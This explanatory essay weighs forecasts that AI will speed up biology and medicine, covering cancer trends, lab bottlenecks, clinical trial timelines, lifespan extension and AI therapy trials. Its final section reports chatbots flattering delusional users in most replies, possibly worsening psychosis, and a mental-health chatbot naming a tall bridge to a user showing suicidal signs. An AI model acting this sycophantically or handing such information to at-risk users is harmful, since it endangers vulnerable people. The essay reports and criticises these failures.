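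Whoever found ART first, nobody yet knows what it does or whether it can edit genes. It is roughly as well understood as CRISPR was in 1987. The agents took a day to complete a search that Anthropic estimates would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. But turning CRISPR into a tool took years of laboratory work, and most of the equivalent work on ART has not been done.

Outsiders have also only begun to check what AI scientists produce. *When AI Does Science* (2025) argues that fluent writing can be mistaken for good reasoning, and that researchers should treat every claim from such a system as a hypothesis. It tested discoveries reported by one system, Kosmos, against simple null models, which show how good a result chance alone would give, and found both promise and pitfalls. In November 2026, Amodei told investors and staff that in medicine "all we have are early results", though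 he still expects a century of progress in a decade, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*

### Checking the cancer forecast

Amodei's cancer forecast is precise enough to check with arithmetic. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, and that human science is therefore already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He adds that cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases seem possible.

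If the death rate falls by 2% each year, 98% of it remains after one year and 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, after two. After t years the remaining share is 0.98^t.

| Years of the present trend | Share of today's death rate left | Yearly fall needed to get there in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 10% |
| 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 148 | 5% | 26% |

A century of the present trend would therefore remove about 87% of cancer deaths, and a 95% cut would take about 148 years. Reaching 95% in ten years would require progress nearly 15 times as fast as today's, but the compressed 21st century assumes a speedup of only about ten times.

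Part of the fall in deaths also comes from people smoking less, and faster laboratory work would not speed that up. A falling death rate is weak evidence about the number of new cases, since a better treatment can save patients without preventing anyone from getting ill.

A 95% cut may still be possible. Amodei hopes for drugs that stop cancers at a very early stage, and for treatments fitted to the genome of each tumour, which today take too much money and expert time to offer widely. Both could make the decline faster than the current 2% a year. The forecast depends on them, because the current trend gives it little support.

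### Slow experiments, poor data and weak models

Several biologists doubt that AI could speed up laboratory work itself by close to tenfold. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty likes Amodei's vision but argues that many bottlenecks are physical. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. To test a protein designed by AI, a laboratory usually has to buy the DNA for it. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020.

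Some of these steps could go faster. A salt-marsh bacterium doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time taken by *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. McCarty estimates that faster-growing bacteria could take a day or two off many experiments. A 10% improvement in a common method would save millions of hours across the more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States. AI could help find many such improvements, but making the whole process ten times faster would require a great many of them.

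Robots could work day and night, but experiments often fail for reasons that nobody thought to record. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket into the cell cultures. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film on the liquid. According to Scripps News, Yuval Elani, a biotechnologist at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

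Poor data may be harder to fix than slow work. Biologists have studied *E. coli* more than any other microbe, yet they don't know what hundreds of its genes do. Studies of people often conflict. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* cites a gene variant that a 2011 paper linked to patients' response to the diabetes drug metformin. A year later, a second study found no effect in people at risk of diabetes. An analysis that pooled five groups of patients then found an effect, but a smaller one. Even a brilliant reader of these papers could not have settled the question without data from more patients.

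Amodei answers that AI would invent better ways to measure. McCarty agrees that this is the way forward, but says that AI needs better data to understand cells, while biologists need new methods, some of them built with AI, to collect that data. Many hope for a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace some experiments, but building one would first take a great many real experiments.

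Even good data from cells or animals may not apply to people. When scientists removed the gene Akt1 from mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. If mice with the same missing gene differ this much, they are an uncertain guide to human patients. Gottweis and colleagues warn that their leukaemia tests can't capture differences between patients or how the body absorbs a drug. Amodei hopes that AI will produce better animal and cell models, or simulations that need neither. Researchers would have to check the first such models and simulations against results in people, which would take as long as human studies take now.

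### AlphaFold and the choice of drug targets

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is the best example of AI solving a biological problem that people had failed to solve for decades. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, though in a narrow field. It also had unusually good training data, because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures, and researchers could check its predictions against known structures.

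Knowing a protein's shape makes it easier to design a molecule that fits it. In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a system that predicts how drugs attach to proteins in unfamiliar cases twice as accurately as the latest version of AlphaFold, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. Other AI tools have also shortened early research. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a drug for lung scarring that went from choice of target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, where traditional methods would have taken three to four years.

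However, the obstacle is often finding the right target in the body rather than designing the drug. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports that Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials fail because they fit the wrong lock. For many diseases, scientists don't know which proteins cause the illness. AlphaFold can show what a protein looks like, but not whether blocking it would help a patient.

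Better design tools could even make this worse. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes aimed at each of the eight most popular targets, Hindustan Times reports, and expects AI to add more. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, predicts that within a decade AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight. He also hopes that 12% of the drugs that enter human trials will win approval, up from 8%. These would be improvements of about 50% in speed and success rate, which is valuable but far short of tenfold. He may be assuming less capable AI than Amodei describes.

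Those who expect more can reply that choosing a target depends on understanding disease, which a virtual biologist should do much better than a design tool. There are early signs of this. Co-Scientist's work on the liver began with choosing targets, and Robin's follow-up experiments pointed to a possible new target in the eye. Nobody will know whether these are the right targets until patients take drugs that act on them.

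## How fast can new treatments, including treatments for ageing, be tested in people?

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to test the drug in people. These tests, called clinical trials, usually run in three phases, and a regulator then reviews the results. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table combines the FDA's typical trial sizes and lengths, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), with success rates for 2014 to 2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

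| Stage | Main question | People | Length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in a large group? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| Review | Do the benefits justify approval? | None | Usually up to a year | 92% |

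Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7%, so about one in 15 drugs that enter trials reaches patients. Other counts are higher, such as the figure of around 12% in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works.

Drugs took a median of 10 years to go from first trial to approval in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months. At this pace, a drug that entered its first trial on the day powerful AI arrived would be approved at the end of Amodei's ten years.

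### Do trials take long because most drugs barely work?

Amodei blames some of the delay on bureaucracy, but much of it on the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge study to show that it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well needs fewer patients and can use faster routes to approval. He thinks such a drug could take about a year from start to finish.

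Statistics support him on the number of patients. When a trial compares the average result in two groups, the number of patients it needs in each group is:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² × sd² / effect²

Here sd is the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between patients, and effect is the difference between groups that the trial is designed to detect. The two z values depend on how much risk of error the researchers accept. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The z values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and n is about 15.7 × sd² / effect².

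Suppose a trial tests a blood pressure drug, the standard deviation is 15 points, the hospitals recruit 50 patients a month, and doctors follow every patient for a year.

| Average fall in blood pressure | Patients per group | Patients in total | Time to recruit | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 392 | 784 | 16 months | 28 months |
| 6 points | 98 | 196 | 4 months | 16 months |
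| 12 points | 25 | 50 | 1 month | 13 months |

Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect. But it shortens the trial by less than half, and doubling the effect again saves only three more months, because the year of follow-up stays the same however good the drug is.

Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. For example, researchers can test drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, in rats whose bones respond much as human bones do. Nearly 84% of Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain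 in late-stage development.

The trials are so large because fractures are rare and hard to predict. Even if a drug prevented every fracture, researchers could not show that it worked until enough people in the comparison group had broken a bone. More effective drugs would need somewhat smaller trials, but researchers would still have to wait for fractures to occur.

Small trials also miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 98 people has only a 9% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 people. Researchers might therefore need few patients to show that a very effective drug works, but thousands to show that it is safe. Doctors may accept uncertainty about safety when treating a deadly cancer, but they are much less likely to accept it for a pill that healthy people would take for decades.

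Manufacturing also takes time, because the company has to show that its factory can make every batch of the drug to the same standard. This is no easier when the drug has a larger effect.

### What the COVID-19 vaccines show

Amodei's main example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and gave it to the first volunteer in March. The FDA gave the first mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, emergency authorisation in December and full approval in August 2021.

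The vaccines worked extremely well, which helped. In the Pfizer trial, 162 people who received a placebo (an injection with no active ingredient) fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. But the trial needed more than 43,000 people, because only a small share would catch the disease within a few months. It finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast. If the infection had been rarer, a trial of the same size would have taken much longer to show that an equally effective vaccine worked.

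Money and urgency also saved time. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials and started large-scale manufacturing before they had results, with governments carrying much of the financial risk. A company would rarely do this for an ordinary drug.

Meeting Amodei's two-month timeline would have required regulators to rely on early data about safety and immune response, because the large trials had not yet begun two months after the first injection in March. Researchers could have deliberately infected volunteers to get an answer sooner, but that would have raised serious ethical problems.

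The Pfizer trial, with 43,000 people, was too small to reveal that the vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Doctors discovered this after the vaccines were in wide use. An early US estimate was about one case per 25,000 second doses in males aged 12 to 29. Even if everyone who got the vaccine in the trial had belonged to that group, researchers would have expected to see only about one case.

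The vaccines are therefore evidence that development can go several times faster than usual, but weaker evidence that better drugs alone would speed it up that much.

### How drugs designed with AI have done

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best-known test case so far. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. The first steps were quick, and a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers raised no major safety concerns, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

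The next trial involved 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that they took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, along with their usual medicines. Researchers measured how much air the patients could force out after a deep breath. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

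This is encouraging for a disease that normally gets steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual results could have changed the averages a lot. The trial was also mainly meant to check safety, as Heffernan points out in *AI is finding drugs faster*. A Phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026, and the company expects to collect the main results by October 2029. Rentosertib entered Phase 1 in 2022, so testing it in people would take more than seven years. AI saved roughly two years before those trials began.

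Several analyses have compared AI-designed drugs with others. *Redefining drug discovery* reports on a 2024 study of drugs that had finished Phase 1 by the end of 2023. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares drugs at small companies that use AI with those at similar companies that do not. Heffernan cites a count of 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials by March 2026.

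| Drugs | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2014 to 2023 (Norstella) | 47% | 28% |
| AI-generated molecules, to the end of 2023 (*Redefining drug discovery*) | 21 of 24 (88%) | About 40%, from a smaller sample |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies (Roland) | 75% | About the same as similar companies |
| 129 AI-enabled drugs, to March 2026 (Heffernan) | 77.8% | 19.5% |

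All three find that AI drugs do well in Phase 1, and none finds a clear advantage in Phase 2. If the 129 drugs went on to succeed at average rates in Phase 3 and regulatory review, about 7.7% of them would reach patients, only slightly more than the 6.7% for all drugs. The samples are small and the definitions differ, so the comparison is rough.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation based on what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and how the body absorbs it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* objects that most AI drugs address well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If so,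 the Phase 1 advantage may come partly from choosing easier problems.

Individual failures fit this pattern. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that never got past an early trial. Heffernan reports that Recursion dropped its drug REC-994 after long-term results looked no different from the natural course of the disease. Schrödinger stopped work on a leukaemia drug after concluding that it had contributed to two deaths.

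Whether the FDA has approved an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. In September 2026 it approved lirafugratinib for a type of bile duct cancer. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug using both computation, including machine learning, and laboratory experiments. Its main trial had 116 patients and no comparison group, and tumours shrank in 46% of them. This supports Amodei's point that regulators can accept a small trial when a drug has a large, visible effect. But AIAIAI.FYI counts no approved AI-discovered drug as of October 2026. It lists zasocitinib as the closest, with a decision due in early 2027, though people also dispute whether that drug counts as AI-discovered.

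### Making the trials themselves faster

AI could also help to run trials, for example by reading patients' records to decide who is eligible. Heffernan reports that in a randomised test on 355 records of cancer patients, staff who used a language model were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for those without it. But they took 37.4 minutes per record instead of 37.8, so the model saved almost no time. More capable AI may do better, especially if nobody has to check its work.

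A bolder idea is to simulate trials before running them. KSL reports that BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, predicted the results of several high-profile trials before they came out. It was right about five of the first six, but missed the failure of a heart drug. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this record is too short to prove much. If such predictions became reliable, companies could drop weak drugs before spending years on them, though regulators would still want real trials of the rest.

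The rules are also changing. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence about drugs, with a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a particular purpose. Singh notes that in December 2025 the agency qualified its first AI tool for clinical trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. These changes clarify what evidence companies may use, but they don't shorten the time patients take to respond to a treatment.

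Changes in 2026 aim more directly to reduce delays. In June the FDA clarified how much manufacturing data it needs before a first trial in people. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says that companies can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only that data. In September the agency opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the FDA reviews each part as it arrives. The agency plans to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by December 18, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026).

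Teslo would go further and copy Australia's system for early trials. Most early trials there can start once an ethics committee approves them. Researchers only have to notify the regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. People in the industry told Teslo that trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States. Faster early trials would also produce more data from people, which would help AI design better drugs.

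The most ambitious American project is SURPASS, which the government launched on September 30, 2026. Over five years, it will pay teams to try "phaseless" trials, which combine the usual phases, and to analyse results while a trial is still running. Its manager, Daria Fedyukina, said she saw no reason why the programme couldn't aim for a tenth of the cost and half the time or less (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). It has no results yet. In October, two members of Congress announced the Faster Clinical Trials Act, which aims to cut costs and recruitment time by at least 30% (UA.News, *US lawmakers to introduce bill to speed up clinical trials*). The bill's Republican sponsor does not expect the House to consider it before 2027.

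Halving development time would matter a great deal because Amodei expects that researchers will still need "a few tries", learning from each round of drugs before starting the next. If development takes ten years, the decade in his scenario has room for one round, however many drugs companies test at once. If it takes five years, there is room for two rounds, and if it takes one year, ten.

Shorter trials also attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. If AI improves drugs but trials stay slow, companies will probably favour diseases where results come quickly over ageing, where they take about the longest.

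### Could people live to 150?

Amodei argues that his forecast of a 150-year lifespan is "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. He adds that some drugs already extend rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years.

The trend in average lifespan is misleading because much of the rise came from fewer deaths early in life. Suppose that out of ten people, four die at age one and six live to 66. Their average lifespan is 40. If medicine saves the four children and they also live to 66, the average rises to 66, although nobody lives longer than the oldest did before. Rich countries have already made most of this gain and cannot repeat it. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease, but trusts the long-term trend because smooth trends often combine very different kinds of progress.

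Even if the trend continues, it doesn't clearly lead to a life expectancy of 150. Life expectancy rose by 35 years, and another 35 would bring it to 110. It would reach 150 only if progress multiplied lifespans instead of adding years to them. An average of 150 would also exceed the longest life on record, 122 years, by 28 years.

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024) found that life expectancy had risen more slowly since 1990 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will survive to 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. Amodei predicts such a breakthrough, so their data undermine his appeal to the trend in life expectancy but don't show that the breakthrough is impossible.

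Curing one disease after another would not be enough to extend people's lives by 75 years. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If medicine halved that risk at every age, a person of 78 would face the risk that a person of 70 faces today, and people would live about eight years longer. Adding 75 years this way would require halving the risk more than nine times, to less than a six-hundredth of today's level.

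A drug that slows ageing could do more, but it would be hard to test. Suppose that, from age 70, such a drug made the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every eight. Researchers give it to 10,000 70-year-olds and a placebo to another 10,000. Normally, about 2% of people that age die within a year. After four years, the researchers would expect about 840 deaths with the drug and 910 without it, a difference slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. After eight years, the difference would be clear, with about 1,740 deaths against 2,060. This imaginary drug is far more powerful than any known treatment, yet the trial would still take most of Amodei's decade. It also wouldn't show whether anyone could reach 150. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not know it yet.

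Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows within months whether a treatment is working. Scientists have built "clocks" that estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. If such a clock proved reliable, a trial could use it instead of counting deaths. Amodei warns that the biomarker must be one that a drug cannot improve without slowing ageing. A drug might change the marks on the DNA while the heart and brain age as before.

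AI could search for better biomarkers in existing data. Long-running health studies have stored blood samples from people who have since died, so researchers could quickly check which measurements predicted a long life. But a measurement can predict death without causing it, so researchers would still have to give people a new drug and wait to see whether lowering the measurement helps.

Experience with osteoporosis suggests that approval of the biomarker could be slow too. Bone density was a well-understood measure, but Teslo reports that qualifying it as a substitute for counting fractures in trials took 12 years. The main obstacles were scattered data, weak funding and an unclear regulatory process. AI could help combine the data, and governments could fix the other two problems without waiting for AI.

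Optimists can reply that people alive today don't need a drug that guarantees 150 years, because a treatment that adds ten years would give researchers ten more years to find the next one. Amodei calls the point at which these gains outpace ageing "escape velocity", though he says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible. Regulators could also approve the first treatments for a specific disease of old age after a trial of ordinary length, while researchers keep following the same patients to see whether they live longer.

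## Could AI lead to cures for most mental illness?

Amodei forecasts cures for most mental illness within a decade of powerful AI arriving. He bases this on a guess that scientists working without AI would find them in the next 100 years. His examples are depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. He also expects better treatments for everyday problems such as a quick temper or poor concentration.

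This forecast could be wrong even if the speed-up is real. If scientists without AI would have needed 300 years to cure most mental illness, research at ten times the speed would still take 30.

Amodei names four routes to cures, which he expects to work together:

- Molecular biology, chemistry and genetics. AI would invent drugs that change brain chemistry and find the genes that raise the risk of illness.
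- Fine-grained measurement and intervention. AI would improve the tools that record many individual neurons, the brain's signalling cells, and change what they do.
- Computational neuroscience. AI would help build models of how networks of neurons produce thoughts and moods, which might reveal what goes wrong in psychosis or depression.
- Behavioural treatment. AI would develop new kinds of therapy, help patients keep to them, and act as a personal coach.

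### Drugs, genes and embryo screening

As with other drug research, AI could speed up psychiatric drug research, partly by finding opportunities that people have missed in existing knowledge. In September 2024 the FDA approved the first schizophrenia drug in decades that works in a new way. It combines xanomeline and trospium. Xanomeline eased psychotic symptoms in trials in the 1990s but caused too much nausea and vomiting. Trospium is an old bladder drug that reduces those side effects and barely enters the brain. An AI with access to research on both drugs might have suggested combining them years earlier, though the combination would still have needed its own trials.

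Genetic research has found few clear targets for treating mental illness. Geneticists have linked 287 regions of the genome to schizophrenia, but most raise the risk only slightly. AI could help work out which genes matter, but researchers would then have to learn how hundreds of small effects combine in a developing brain.

Amodei thinks embryo screening could probably prevent most mental illness without waiting for that knowledge. Couples using IVF would choose the embryo with the lowest genetic risk. Current genetic scores explain about 7% of the variation in people's liability to schizophrenia, and less in people without European ancestry. If 1% of people develop the illness, a standard statistical model implies that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five would halve a child's risk, to about 0.5%. About 200 couples would therefore have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. Better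 scores would help only up to a point, because even the identical twin of someone with schizophrenia often doesn't develop it.

Screening also does not help people who are already ill. Schizophrenia usually appears in early adulthood, so screening would prevent few cases within a decade. Supporters see screening as a way for parents to spare a child from suffering. Critics fear that it would devalue people with mental illness, benefit mainly the rich, and spread to traits such as intelligence. Amodei expects controversy but guesses that most people would accept screening for severe disorders.

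### Mapping the brain

In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, described a complete wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, with a record of how all its neurons fire, as impossible to get. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in the part of a mouse's brain that processes sight while the animal watched videos. They then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, photographed them with five electron microscopes over about six months, and used AI to reconstruct more than 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses, the connections between neurons. People have corrected the AI's tracing for only some of the neurons.

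Complete maps of neurons and their connections exist only for animals much smaller than humans. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Google and several partner research groups took about ten years to make it. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many.

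AI could make brain mapping much cheaper, because most of the cost comes from people correcting mistakes in the tracing. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates that this checking would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for one mouse brain, more than 95% of the total. If AI removed 95% of the cost, a map would be 20 times cheaper. Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, hopes to make maps 100 times cheaper by also using cheaper microscopes and labelling neurons with different combinations of proteins, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that a full map of a mouse brain is possible in about five years for $100 million.

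The human brain is an even clearer example of why people can't do this work by hand. In one project, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each human neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that checking a whole brain at that rate would take about 300 billion hours, or some 150 million years of full-time work. Millions of AI copies could help substantially with a task of that size.

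A map of the brain's wiring doesn't explain an illness. Scientists have had a nearly complete map of a small worm's 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't fully predict its behaviour. The map leaves out much of the chemistry and doesn't show how the network changes over time. Researchers would also need to compare many healthy and ill brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main obstacle to better brain models is a lack of good experimental data, not of hardware or algorithms.

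Changing what neurons do is harder still in people. With optogenetics, one of the tools Amodei mentions, researchers can switch chosen neurons on and off with light. They have to add a gene to those neurons and then get light into the brain, so they use the method mainly in animals.

### Can artificial networks explain real brains?

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. The model also accounts for where the mouse is looking, how wide its pupils are and whether it is running. The part of the model shared across mice was trained on data from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice.

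The researchers could then adapt the model to a new mouse with less than 30 minutes of recordings. Models trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour to reach the same accuracy, 0.65 on a scale where 1 is the highest score possible given the noise in the recordings. The adapted model also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos.

Scientists can run thousands of experiments on such a model and test only the most interesting results in animals. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used the model to describe what neurons in the mapped cubic millimetre respond to. The paper combined those descriptions with the wiring map and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, even across different visual areas.

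Amodei makes the bolder claim that networks trained without any brain data can also help explain brains. Interpretability researchers can examine every unit of an artificial network without surgery. In 2020, some of them found units in an image-recognition network that respond where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area, which often marks the edge of an object. Neuroscientists later found neurons in mice that respond to similar boundaries. Both the network and the mouse brain have to separate objects from their backgrounds, so training and evolution may have produced the same solution.

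Individual neurons almost never control a behaviour alone, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026). They work in combination, as the units of an artificial neural network do, so methods for studying one kind of network may help in studying the other.

The usual objection is that brains and artificial networks differ too much. Real neurons send timed electrical pulses, respond to many chemicals, and learn in ways scientists only partly understand. Amodei accepts these differences but suspects most don't matter for the interesting questions about how networks compute.

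He may be right about vision, but the objection is stronger for mental illness. Antidepressants and antipsychotics act on the brain's chemical signals, which ordinary artificial networks leave out. It is also unclear what network could stand in for a depressed brain the way an image-recognition network stands in for the visual system.

### Can a chatbot treat depression?

Behavioural treatment has the most direct evidence, because researchers can test a chatbot on people within weeks. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, and the rest went on a waiting list.

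Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). But after four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, so users might have made over 40% of that progress without the chatbot.

A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. People on it know they are getting no treatment, while people with a chatbot may feel better because they expect to, or because they are getting attention. The trial can't separate these effects from those of the therapy itself. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, which someone using an ordinary chatbot at home can't count on.

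Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in 147 adults over three weeks. Both chatbots lowered one depression score by nearly half a standard deviation more than no treatment did, but neither clearly improved anxiety, well-being or a second depression score. The therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT on any measure, and only 39% of its users completed all the sessions. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest difference.

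A larger trial in Israel gave 995 distressed students a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a place on a waiting list. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* reports that anxiety ended about 2.2 points lower on a 21-point scale with Kai than in either other group, and the benefit lasted three months. But Kai's users improved by only one point, and the rest of the gap appeared because anxiety rose in the other groups. Group therapy did no better than waiting, so this result doesn't show that Kai matches good human therapy. The effect on depression was not significant once the researchers adjusted for other differences between students.

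Other results are weaker. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) describes a trial in which 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities received either a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book. After a year, the groups had almost the same levels of anxiety and depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of chatbots that teach people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It finds a modest benefit for depression but none for anxiety, the reverse of the Israeli result.

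AI may already be able to conduct a good therapy session. In a study by the company Limbic, clinicians rated sessions without knowing whether a person or an AI had led them, and they gave higher scores to AI systems that used Limbic's software than to human therapists. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* also reports recovery rates of 51.7% among the software's heaviest users and 32.8% among those who used it less. But these people were not randomly assigned to use it more or less, and those who were already improving may have been more willing to continue.

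Several of these trials used models from 2024 or early 2025, so newer chatbots might do better. A fall of a few points on a questionnaire is far from a cure, but it could still be valuable, since even in rich countries fewer than half of adults with mental illness receive any treatment.

### When chatbots make people worse

Many people already use chatbots for mental health support outside clinical trials and without a therapist. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents do so, depending on the group surveyed. It also cites OpenAI data suggesting that over a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress.

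The most alarming reports concern psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and may hold false beliefs called delusions. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' replies were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The researchers studied these people because they had been harmed, so the analysis can't show how common such harm is.

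Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched medical records and found psychosis linked to chatbots in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or about one in 7,700, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot seemed to worsen existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and rarely seemed to trigger new ones. The true number could be higher, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots and some people never see a doctor. *The Parallel Consultation* warns that current evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, since people may also turn to chatbots because they are becoming ill.

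Chatbots can also miss signs of suicidal thoughts. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* describes a test in which Stanford researchers told chatbots that they had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. One chatbot sold for mental health expressed sympathy and then named a bridge. Nick Haber, who led the research, blames the way companies build these systems to be helpful, when a therapist sometimes has to push back. An AI coach of the kind Amodei imagines would sometimes need to disagree with users who want it to agree.

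### Why psychiatry is harder than most of medicine

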